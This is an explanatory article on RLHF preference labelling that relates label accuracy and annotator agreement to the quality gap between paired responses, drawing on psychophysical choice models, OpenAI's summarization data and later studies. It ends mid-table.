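# Quality gaps between paired responses and the accuracy of preference labels

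## A preference label as a two-choice test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgments of its answers. Developers sample two of the model's answers to a prompt and show both to a rater, who picks the better one. The rater may be a paid annotator, a specialist or another language model, called an LLM judge. Each pick becomes a preference label, which records one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the rest of the process into two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well.

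The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to train a reward model. Developers subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, convert the difference into a probability with a sigmoid (an S-shaped function), and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The calculation doesn't include how much better the chosen response was. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers often reduce rankings to "chosen" and "rejected" and leave the margin out of the training objective because binary data are easy to optimize. Training then treats a label on two nearly identical answers the same as a label on a good answer and a terrible one.

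The accuracy of preference labels is how often they name the response that is better by some stated standard. This standard, called a reference measure, has to come from outside the rater, for example from unit tests for code or a panel of experts. Accuracy differs from agreement, which means that two raters choose the same response, because both raters can make the same mistake. A rater who scores 75% on one batch of pairs may score 60% on the next without having got any worse, because the responses in the second batch are closer in quality. Separating the rater's skill from the difficulty of the pairs requires a model of how choices depend on the difference in quality, and psychologists have had one for about a century.

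### The forced choice

In a two-alternative forced-choice task (2AFC), an observer gets two stimuli, such as two lights or two weights, and must say which is brighter or heavier, with no option to answer "I can't tell." The experimenter repeats the task with differences of many sizes and plots the choices against the size of the difference. In the speed-judgment example in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, the curve shows the probability that a test stimulus looks faster than a fixed reference at each test speed.

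Preference labelling has the same structure, with two responses in place of two stimuli and "better" in place of "faster". In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* applied the same reasoning to handwriting specimens and English compositions, which can't be measured on a physical scale. An observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and Thurstone used that inconsistency to measure how far apart two specimens are. The more evenly an observer's answers split, the closer together the specimens must be.

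A forced choice always produces a winner, even when the responses barely differ in quality. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an example with two LLM judges. When the judges scored responses one at a time on a 10-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge's scores significantly favoured one side overall. When forced to choose, both judges still picked winners, and on questions with near-zero score gaps the winner often flipped across repeated judgments. This doesn't establish that the responses were equally good, because the scores came from the judges themselves rather than an outside standard, and a 10-point scale is coarse.

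### The choice curve

Call the difference in quality between the two responses the quality gap. A rater's choice curve (psychophysicists say "psychometric function") is the probability that the rater picks a given response, as a function of that gap. The form used throughout is

P(first chosen) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) F(β(Δ + b))

with these parts:

- Δ is the signed quality gap: the quality of the first response minus the quality of the second, on the reference measure. It is negative when the second response is better. Its absolute size is δ.
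- F is an S-shaped function that turns a number into a probability. It has to be symmetric, so that F(0) = ½ and F(−x) = 1 − F(x).
- β is the rater's sensitivity, the steepness of the curve. Doubling β has the same effect on an unbiased rater's choices as doubling every gap.
- b is the position bias, a preference for the first or second slot, in units of quality. If b = 0.5, the rater splits evenly when the second response is better by half a point. A negative b favours the second slot.
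- λ is the lapse rate, the share of comparisons that the rater answers at random whatever the gap. Half of those random answers turn out right by luck, so accuracy can never exceed 1 − λ/2. A rater with λ = 0.1 tops out at 95%.

The lapse term comes from experiments on perception, where people blink, drift off, or press the wrong key. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show why it is worth including. In their example, an observer does six blocks of about 50 trials each and makes one slip on the last, easiest trial. That slip cuts the estimated slope of the curve roughly in half if the experimenter assumes that lapses never happen, but barely changes it if the curve includes a lapse term. Their λ is the error rate at an arbitrarily wide gap, which is half of the λ in the formula above, so the two values can't be compared directly. A later section covers the evidence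 on whether annotators answer some comparisons at random.

### Bradley–Terry and Thurstone

The formula does not specify F. The two standard choices for F give the two standard models of paired comparison, assuming for now that λ and b are zero.

If F is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the curve becomes P(first chosen) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). If r₁ and r₂ are the two qualities, each multiplied by β, this equals e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), which is the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Developers normally fit this model when they train a reward model, with r as the reward score. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) credits Zermelo with proposing the Bradley–Terry model first, in 1929, for chess.

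Because r absorbs β, labels alone reveal only the product of the rater's sensitivity and the quality gap between responses. A data set full of 60/40 splits could therefore come from a sensitive rater comparing responses of similar quality or from an insensitive rater comparing responses that differ widely. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, because doing so requires a reference measure that gives the gap independently.

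If F is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, the result is the simplest version of Thurstone's model, his Case V. He got there by describing what might go on inside the observer:

1. Each specimen produces an impression somewhere on an internal scale of excellence.
2. The impression varies from one occasion to the next, with a normal distribution around a typical value. Its standard deviation, σ, is the same for every specimen.
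3. The observer names whichever specimen made the higher impression on this occasion.

The difference between two independent impressions has mean Δ and standard deviation √2σ. The chance that it comes out positive is therefore Φ(Δ/(√2σ)), and this is the choice curve with β = 1/(√2σ). Sensitivity in this form is just the inverse of noise. Thurstone wrote the equation the other way round, to get from observed choices back to the scale: the separation S₁ − S₂ equals 1.4142 times the z-score of the observed proportion, with σ as the unit. (The z-score of a proportion is the point on a standard normal distribution with that proportion below it.)

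Thurstone's general law also allows the amount of noise to differ between specimens and the impressions of two specimens to be correlated. An observer in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, which doesn't change the comparison, while a striking specimen may make its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the difference. Case V leaves out unequal noise and correlation, and Thurstone recommended it only for rather coarse scaling. He also extended the law from one observer to a group in which each member judges each pair once. This extension is closer to how annotation works, but it requires that the group not be "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

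The choice between the logistic and normal curves hardly matters in the middle of the range. Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in applications, citing a comparison on typewriter carbon papers. The table below aligns the curves at the threshold, the gap at which a rater reaches 75% accuracy. Without lapses or bias, the threshold is 0.674/β for the normal curve and 1.099/β for the logistic, so the same rater's β is about 1.6 times as large on the logistic curve. The last column keeps the normal rater's β and adds a 10% lapse rate.

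| Gap, in multiples of the lapse-free threshold | Accuracy, logistic | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, normal with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 61.9% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 91.1% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.7% |

At wide gaps, the logistic curve predicts somewhat more errors than the normal curve, but a modest lapse rate makes a bigger difference than the choice of F. When fitting a curve, fixing λ at zero is therefore probably a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong F.

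More seriously, both models assume that quality can be measured on a single scale and that raters agree about where things fall on it. Bradley found that the logistic model usually fitted his data from food technology and consumer testing. When it failed, often one of the products had a characteristic the others lacked, and people reacted to that. He also gives a small example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge preferred diet one in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the second in 7 of 10. With both judges' results pooled, the three diets win 8, 12 and 10 times, a near-tie that comes from combining two people with different tastes. A near-even split among annotators could likewise mean a small quality gap or a large disagreement about what counts as good.

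### From the signed curve to accuracy

Two easily confused graphs are both called the psychometric function. The signed choice curve plots the probability of choosing the first response against Δ. It is S-shaped, rising from λ/2 when the second response is far better to 1 − λ/2 when the first is far better. The accuracy curve plots the probability of a correct label against δ. It starts at 50%, because there is no quality difference to guide the choice when δ is zero, and rises as the gap grows.

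May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, show that for an observer without bias, the accuracy curve follows the positive half of the noise's cumulative distribution. With logistic or normal noise, the curve is steepest at a gap of zero and flattens steadily instead of forming an S-shape, so each equal increase in the gap adds fewer correct labels than the last.

Position bias makes accuracy depend on whether the better response comes first or second. When it comes first, the rater is right with probability λ/2 + (1 − λ)F(β(δ + b)); when it comes second, b changes sign. With a normal curve for F, β = 1, λ = 0.1, b = 0.5 and a quality gap of one point (δ = 1), the rater picks the better response 89% of the time if it comes first and 67% if it comes second. The average over both orders is 78%, compared with 81% for the same rater without the bias. Randomizing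 the order keeps the bias from systematically favouring either response, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, notes that researchers often describe forced choice as "bias-free", though their own data often show observers favouring one of the two intervals.

### d′, a scale for discriminability

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from the observer's bias towards one answer. It measures the ability to tell them apart with d′ ("d-prime"), which Landy defines as the distance between the average evidence in two situations, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a pair of responses, d′ is δ/σ, where δ is the gap between the rater's average impressions of the two responses and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in those impressions.

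For an unbiased rater who never lapses, Thurstone's argument then gives

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

d′ is the z-score of the accuracy multiplied by √2, because every comparison involves two noisy impressions. An accuracy of 75% has a z-score of 0.674, so d′ ≈ 0.95. Some authors define d′ on the difference between the two impressions, which makes it larger by a factor of √2, so a d′ from another paper needs checking before it is compared with these.

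Landy also proves that the area under an observer's ROC curve equals the accuracy of the same observer, if unbiased, in a forced choice between two stimuli. An area of 0.75, for example, corresponds to 75% correct. The curve describes an observer who sees one stimulus at a time and says whether a signal is present. It plots the rate of correct yeses against the rate of false ones for every possible degree of strictness.

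Substituting β = 1/(√2σ) into d′ = δ/σ gives

d′ = √2βδ

for a normal curve with no bias and no lapses. So d′ grows in proportion to the gap, and it belongs to a rater and a pair together. To say that an annotator "has a d′ of 0.95" makes no sense until somebody says on which pairs. The quantity that might travel with the rater is β, and even that comes with a condition. May and Solomon model the observer as first converting the stimulus into an internal signal, and the conversion need not be a straight line. If the reference measure is the number of unit tests passed, going from 2 to 4 may impress a rater more than going from 92 to 94, and then one β won't cover both.

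Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applied the theory to three language models answering factual questions and found two further reasons for caution. The equal-noise assumption failed in all 42 of his conditions. He was measuring the models' confidence in their own answers, so the assumption may still hold for LLM judges, but it needs checking. Small differences in accuracy also produced large differences in d′ when accuracy was near 100%, as with one model that got 97.5% right in a four-way choice. The two-way formula has the same problem, because d′ rises by about 0.39 between 98% and 99% correct but by only about 0.04 between 55% and 56%.

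### What a pooled accuracy hides

Suppose a rater labels 200 pairs. In 100 of them the responses are close in quality, and the rater gets 55 right. In the other 100 the gap is wide, and the rater gets 95 right. The pooled accuracy is 150 out of 200, or 75%, which the formula converts to d′ ≈ 0.95.

The d′ is about 0.18 for the close half of the pairs, which is barely better than guessing, and about 2.33 for the wide half, so no pair is near the pooled figure of 0.95. On a normal curve, the wide gaps are 13 times the size of the close ones. The pooled figure is also lower than the average of the two values, 1.25. If every pair had that average d′, 81% of the labels would be correct, six points more than in the actual set. The difference arises because the accuracy curve flattens as the gap grows, so the extra gap in the wide pairs adds too little accuracy to make up for the small gap in the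 close ones. Of the 50 wrong labels, 45 are in the close half.

If the rater stays exactly the same but the mix changes to 160 close pairs and 40 wide ones, accuracy drops to 63%. The change in mix causes the drop, but someone who saw only the overall accuracy would conclude that the rater had become careless.

Accuracy can also rank two raters in the wrong order when they label different pairs. A second rater with half the first rater's sensitivity, labeling only pairs with wide quality gaps, would get about 79% right, compared with the first rater's 75% on the original mix. On the same 200 pairs as the first rater, the second would get about 66% right.

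## Summary comparisons at OpenAI: agreement from 65% to 95%

Data from an early RLHF project at OpenAI show how much the same people's results can vary with the pairs they compare. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Each post came with a "TL;DR", its author's summary in a sentence or two, which the team used as a reference summary. The reference summaries were among the texts being compared, not a standard of quality, and raters often preferred a model's summary to the reference.

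The team hired labelers through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and fired the weakest performers as the project went on. Before comparing two summaries, labelers read them without seeing the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. Then they marked on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers did some of the comparisons themselves.

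The team measured agreement by counting how often two people preferred the same summary. They ignored the confidence ratings and excluded comparisons in which either person was indifferent, so a labeler who guessed would score 50%. Excluding these comparisons probably raises the rates, because people are most likely to be indifferent when two summaries are close in quality. Stiennon and colleagues describe this as a way to assess "labeler accuracy", but they judge each labeler against another person's choices, and the researchers often disagreed among themselves.

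### The same people, different pairs

The table gives agreement rates by type of pair, with one standard error where the team reported one. A supervised model was trained to imitate human-written summaries. An RL policy is a supervised model further trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Temperature is a sampling setting, and higher values make the output more random. The sizes 1.3B and 6.7B are in billions of parameters.

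| Pair | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-temperature samples from one RL policy | Researchers | about 65% |
| Two samples from the 6.7B RL policy | Labelers | 60.4% ± 5.9% |
| Two samples from the 1.3B supervised model | Researchers | 73% ± 4% |
| Two samples from the 1.3B supervised model | Labeler and researcher | 77% ± 2% |
| Two samples from the 1.3B supervised model | Labelers | 68.6% ± 1.7% |
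| Two samples from the 6.7B supervised model | Labelers | 70.8% ± 2.6% |
| High-temperature supervised sample and human reference | Researchers | about 80% |
| Model summary and human reference, final evaluations | Labelers | 73% ± 2% |
| Pairs the researchers had discussed | Researchers | about 95% |

The researchers agreed on 80% of pairs rather than 65% because the pairs were different, not because they had become better judges of summaries. When the quality gap is wider, both raters are more likely to pick the better summary, and so to agree. Agreement therefore rises from 50% much as accuracy does, although the numbers differ. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 68% of pairs. Two samples from one model tend to share its strengths and faults, which keeps most gaps small. On pairs from one supervised model, the researchers agreed 73% of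 the time, which is between their other two rates.

The 95% agreement comes from comparisons that the researchers had discussed, so their choices were no longer independent. Discussion may have helped them notice an error that one of them had missed, which would make the labels more accurate. It may also have led them to adopt the more persuasive person's choice, or to agree on a rule such as "inaccuracy is worse than a missing detail". All of these raise agreement. Stiennon and colleagues also don't tie the 95% to one type of pair, so it isn't directly comparable to the 65% and the 80%.

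Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard error of that four-point difference is about 4.5 points, so it is probably noise. Labelers agreed with one another 68.6% of the time, and the eight-point difference between that rate and the 77% is less likely to be chance. Careful researchers and noisier labelers would explain part of it, but then the researchers should have agreed with each other more often than they did. The three rates may come from different subsets of the pairs or from different labelers.

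Choosing between a model's summary and a human's can also be hard. In the final evaluations, labelers compared model summaries with human references and agreed with each other 73% of the time, only a few points above their rate on pairs from one supervised model. The models in those evaluations wrote at temperature zero, and the team had found that very low temperatures gave better summaries. The researchers' 80% agreement came from high-temperature samples, which probably contained more obvious mistakes.

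Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest pairs, and about 85% of the time when the most proficient labelers judged the easiest pairs. Skill and difficulty both differ between these two figures, so the figures alone don't show how much of the 20-point gap is due to each.

The same problem affects the overall figure. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time across the reward model's training data. Based on the team's counts for the final reward model, about 44% of the labels compared a model's summary with the human reference, 41% compared two samples from the same policy, and 15% compared two different models or selection methods. This mix was unplanned because the team chose which policies to sample from as the project went along, and the 72% depends partly on those choices.

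Some of the disagreement comes from the labelers. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting helps cancel out individual labelers' mistakes and quirks, but not preferences they all share.

### What else differs between the pairs

A widening quality gap would produce the rise in agreement from 65% to 80%, but nobody measured quality independently for any of these comparisons. The main reason to think that a supervised sample and a human reference differ more in quality is that people agree about them more often, so using the gap to explain the agreement is largely circular.

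The pairs also differ in ways mostly unrelated to the size of the quality gap. Two samples from one RL policy are likely to be similar in length and style, while a model's summary and a Reddit user's may not be. Length influenced these labelers, accounting for about a third of the advantage that human feedback gave the 6.7B model over supervised training. If two raters both lean towards the longer summary, they will agree more often on pairs with unequal lengths, whichever summary is better.

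Low agreement can come from a conflict between criteria. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered most of her worries but included doubts about trying on dresses that she hadn't expressed. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Like Bradley's two pork judges, the labelers may have split because they had different priorities, with some favoring coverage and others accuracy.

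In one of the project's tests, one summary in each pair was meant to be better. The team asked labelers to improve existing summaries, then showed both versions to different labelers, who didn't know which one was the edit. This second group preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time. The rate was 88.6% when the edit made the summary longer and 76.2% when it made it shorter. Additions may have been more useful than cuts, or the labelers may have preferred longer summaries. The editors also came from the same trained workforce as the judges, so their edits are not an independent standard of quality.

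### Choosing from four options in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by several of the same people, reported a much lower rate, with an author and a labeler agreeing on TL;DR summaries only 38% ± 5% of the time. That is still above chance, because they were choosing the best of four summaries, and random choices would agree 25% of the time. In a two-way comparison, where random choices agree 50% of the time, a rate of 38% would mean that labelers tended to choose the opposite of what the authors chose.

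A rough way to compare the two projects is to compute (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance), the fraction of the distance between chance and perfect agreement that the raters covered.

| Who is compared | 2019, four options | Share of distance | 2020, two options | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 61% ± 5% | 48% | 73% ± 4% | 46% |
| Labelers with each other | 46% ± 2% | 28% | 68.6% ± 1.7% | 37% |
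| Labelers with researchers | 38% ± 5% | 17% | 77% ± 2% | 54% |

On this scale, the researchers were about as consistent in 2019 as in 2020, but the labelers' agreement with them rose from 17% to 54%. The correction is crude, because picking the best of four summaries also means ruling out three others, and the two projects used summaries from different models. The 2019 summaries came from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that had no training in summarization. Still, the rise is too large to attribute to the number of options, and it fits the changes the team made between projects. In 2019, labelers worked under a fast-turnaround system that made quality control difficult. In 2020, the researchers trained them directly, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback.

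(The 2019 paper contradicts itself here. Its main text gives 46% as the author–labeler rate on TL;DR, while the appendix lists 46% as the rate between labelers and 38% as the author–labeler rate. The appendix describes the sample and gives standard errors, so its values are probably the right ones.)

The 2019 labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with Ziegler and colleagues 38% of the time, as one would expect if the labelers shared a habit that the researchers didn't. The researchers suspected that labelers checked mainly for copying, since copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to verify. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. That preference is stronger evidence than the gap in agreement rates that labelers can agree because they share a shortcut. The gap is only about one and a half standard errors,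 and on a second task, picking the most cheerful continuation of a story, labelers agreed slightly more with the researchers than with each other.

### Agreement by pair source in later data

Later data sets don't support a simple rule that people agree about responses from different models and disagree about responses from the same one. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, reports that agreement between human annotators approached 80% on 300 pairs of responses, each pair from two different language models. The OpenAI researchers found similar agreement, 80%, on supervised samples and human references.

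*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports much lower agreement. Seven readers judged 60 pairs, each with one text from a reasoning model and one from a comparison model. On average, two readers agreed on overall preference only 51.9% of the time. Krippendorff's α, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from −0.003 to 0.074 across the three pairings of models. Yet in two of those pairings, the readers as a group leaned towards the reasoning model. Their written explanations suggest that they disagreed, even though the texts came from different models, because some put clarity of narrative first and others emotional immediacy.

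Raters can also agree often on same-policy pairs, particularly if they can decline to choose. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house experts and annotators hired from the general public judged 209 pairs sampled from one model, Baichuan2-13B, and could call the two responses equal. When the researchers considered only "better" and "worse" judgments, the groups agreed 77% of the time and made opposite choices 6.5% of the time. The remaining 16.5% were presumably pairs that one group called equal. If so, excluding those as well, as OpenAI did, would raise agreement to about 92%. The prompts included logic and mathematics, where one answer may be plainly wrong, so the high rate may also reflect wider quality gaps than are usual between two Reddit summaries.

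A direct test would have the same raters judge both kinds of pairs, with the same models, prompts and rule for ties. These three studies differ on nearly all of those points.

### Should training data favour high agreement?

If annotators agree mostly when the gap in quality is wide, a developer who keeps only unanimous pairs ends up with a training set of easy comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) make this argument in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using OpenAI's data. They contrast a pair of summaries that split 22 votes evenly with another pair where all 22 votes favored the same summary. They think such differences in agreement largely reflect what they call the quality differential, and that a reward model trained only on lopsided pairs may learn only superficial signs of a good summary.

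To test this, they took comparisons that more than one person had labeled and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a balanced spread of agreement levels and one a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on the balanced set learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy, and the model trained on low-agreement pairs did clearly worse than the rest.

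Gooding and Mansoor then compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries on four qualities. Consistency here means getting the article's facts right. The table gives Kendall rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
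|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

These results are less favourable to the argument than the accuracy test. The high-agreement model did best on factual consistency, which is not a superficial quality, but its average across the four columns was 0.57, the same as for the model trained on the spread. The model trained on the random sample had the highest average, 0.63. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random set had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the spread, because relatively few pairs had repeat labels. Yet the models trained on these two sets had correlations for consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. If training sets with similar agreement can produce such different results, the particular pairs in a sample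 of 2,000 may matter as much as their agreement levels.

For the last test, they used each reward model to train a small summarizer. The reward model trained on the spread produced the summarizer with the highest scores on ROUGE, which counts overlapping words between a summary and a human reference. The high-agreement model produced no improvement on two of the three versions of ROUGE, and the low-agreement model produced the worst summarizer. But ROUGE is a weak measure of quality. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, the summary with the higher ROUGE score was the one the labeler preferred only 57.7% of the time on pairs from the 1.3B supervised model and 49.9% on pairs from the RL policy.

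There is strong evidence against training on low-agreement pairs, and suggestive evidence for training on a range of agreement levels rather than only on high-agreement pairs. The claim that agreement rises with the quality gap is still an inference, because Gooding and Mansoor had votes but no separate measure of the gap.

An experiment outside language supports the practical advice. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run from people's preferences between clips of its movement. Fifty people judged each pair of clips. After the first round of feedback, they trained reward models on 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 with the lowest, or 100 drawn at random. In the scores below, 1 means the figure did as well as one trained directly on the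 task's programmed reward.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |

Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within a standard deviation. Low-agreement pairs did worst in every case. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest and lowest sets shared 27 of them, which makes the two sets harder to compare. The experiment offers no evidence on why high-agreement pairs did worse than random ones. They may teach superficial cues or cover a narrower range of movements.

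Metcalf and colleagues could also check the crowd's majority choice against the programmed reward, whereas OpenAI's agreement figures have no such reference measure. In the first round, the crowd judged the same clips for all three tasks, and the majority picked the clip with the higher reward 75% of the time for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Accuracy varied by 17 points because the question determined what counted as a gap and how easily people could see it. Agreement wasn't a dependable guide to accuracy. Over the ten rounds, agreement within the crowd rose from poor to moderate, but in the last two rounds the majority's choices for walking matched the programmed reward less often.

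Other work on filtering has found mostly similar results. Stiennon and colleagues found that including low-confidence labels improved their reward model, though less than high-confidence labels did, and that dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers a chatbot tuned for engaging conversation, reports that reward models learned effectively from data without unanimous agreement, but warns that factual tasks may need stricter standards. That caution makes sense, because a split vote may reflect real differences in taste in casual conversation but often means that somebody missed an error on a factual question.

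Even when contested pairs stay in the training data, a reward model's scores may not reflect the disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trained reward models on every annotator's label instead of the majority choice. The models still predicted similar score differences for pairs that divided annotators and pairs with high agreement.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons three days later and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. The researchers then tested models only on pairs where participants had originally marked one response "much better", because people had been more consistent on those. The labels for these pairs are less noisy, but a model will probably score higher on them than on the full mix that participants saw.

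## Two samples from one model: how the spread of quality sets label accuracy

Nobody measured the quality gaps in OpenAI's summary comparisons. When both responses come from the same model, though, the quality spread, s, determines how large the gaps tend to be. The spread is the standard deviation of quality among a model's responses to one prompt. A model that answers equally well every time has a spread of zero, so all its pairs are ties. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, combined the spread with an assumption about raters to calculate the share of labels that will be correct.

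### What the calculation assumes about raters

The assumption is that a label is correct with probability ξ(δ), where δ is the quality gap and ξ is any increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. Sun and colleagues took this assumption from psychological research on relative judgment. All the accuracy curves described earlier satisfy it, including those with lapses.

The assumption allows many shapes for the curve but is strict in two other ways. It requires a rater to do at least as well as chance at every gap, which excludes someone who reliably falls for a confident wrong answer. It also treats all pairs with the same gap as equally hard, which can't be quite true if one gap comes from a misspelt word and the other from a subtle error in a proof.

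For their worked example, Sun and colleagues chose the Bradley–Terry curve, ξ(δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−βδ)), with β as the rater's sensitivity.

They also suggest that the randomness might come from differences between annotators. In their account, each annotator has a fixed bias towards or against each response and would always label a given pair the same way, but these biases vary from one annotator to another. Thurstone instead attributed the noise to variation within a single observer. Both explanations lead to the same kind of curve, but people are inconsistent when they repeat their own comparisons, which suggests that at least some of the noise is within the rater.

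### How far apart two samples fall

Suppose that the quality of a model's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the developer samples two of them independently. The variances add, so the signed gap Δ has mean zero and variance 2s². Ignoring the sign gives the distribution of δ:

g(δ) = (1/(s√π)) e^(−δ²/(4s²)), for δ ≥ 0

This density is highest at zero, so two samples from one model are often nearly equal in quality. The average gap is 1.13s and the median is 0.95s. More than a quarter of pairs differ by less than 0.5s, and only about one pair in six differs by more than 2s.

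Average accuracy is the accuracy at each gap, weighted by how often that gap occurs:

average accuracy = ∫₀^∞ ξ(δ) g(δ) dδ

The table splits this integral into four ranges for a rater with a normal choice curve. The noise in the rater's impression of a single response has a standard deviation equal to s.

| Gap | Share of pairs | Accuracy in this range | Share of all wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
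| Below 0.5s | 28% | 57% | 48% |
| 0.5s to s | 24% | 70% | 29% |
| s to 2s | 32% | 84% | 21% |
| Above 2s | 16% | 96% | 2% |

Overall, this rater gets 75% of labels right. Nearly half of the mistakes come from the 28% of pairs closest in quality, where choosing the wrong response does the least harm.

### The printed figures and a missing factor of two

Sun and colleagues give the same four values of average accuracy for the Bradley–Terry curve in their preprint, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), and in the version published at ICLR. These values don't match the formulas around them. The appendix correctly gives the variance of β times the gap as 2β²s², and the density in the preprint's main text implies the same variance. The printed accuracies are correct only if the variance is β²s², as if the quality of one of the two responses didn't vary.

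| β²s² | Printed accuracy | Recomputed with variance 2β²s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 88.3% |

The first two recomputed values match the second and third printed values, which makes the error easy to spot. The error understates accuracy by four or five points. It doesn't affect the paper's argument, which depends only on the direction of the trend, or its experiments, which simulated labels directly.

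Those simulations also allow a rough test of the normal assumption. The researchers generated responses from six language models and scored them with an existing reward model. They treated its scores as the true quality, then produced noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry curve at six levels of sensitivity. The table shows the resulting error rates for prompts from two Anthropic data sets, Harmless and Helpful. The last column gives the error rates expected under a single normal distribution, with its spread set to match the Harmless result at β = 1.

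| β | Wrong labels, Harmless | Wrong labels, Helpful | Predicted for Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | 28% (matched) |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The fit is good for such a simple model. The sensitive raters' error rate is about a percentage point higher than the model predicts, probably because s differs between prompts. Prompts with a small spread contribute extra near-ties, and sensitive raters get almost no other pairs wrong. The raters here follow the assumed curve by construction, so the table tests only the assumption about quality.

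Sun and colleagues trained reward models on these labels. The usual Bradley–Terry model performed best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With noisier labels, its performance fell more than that of a plain classifier trained to tell winning responses from losing ones without using the pairings.

### An exact formula for normal noise

With logistic noise, the integral needs a computer. With normal noise it has an exact solution. Call the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison σ_c (√2σ in Thurstone's terms), and define

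k = √2·s/σ_c

which is the same as s/σ, the model's quality spread divided by the noise in a single impression. Then, with angles in radians,

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(k)/π

The formula follows from a picture:

1. Divide the signed gap by its standard deviation, √2s, and the noise by σ_c. Plot the results as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. Both are standard normal and independent, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.
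2. Suppose the first response is better, which puts the point in the right half of the plane. The rater picks the wrong response only if the noise is negative and outweighs the gap, which happens when the vertical coordinate is below −k times the horizontal one.
3. These points fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 − arctan(k), out of the half-plane's total of π. The error rate is therefore 1/2 − arctan(k)/π.

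The same setup gives the rate at which two equally sensitive raters agree. Each rater perceives the true gap plus some noise. If their noise is independent, the two perceived gaps have a correlation of k²/(1 + k²), and a standard result for normal variables gives the probability that they have the same sign:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(k²/(1 + k²))/π

| k | Accuracy | Agreement |
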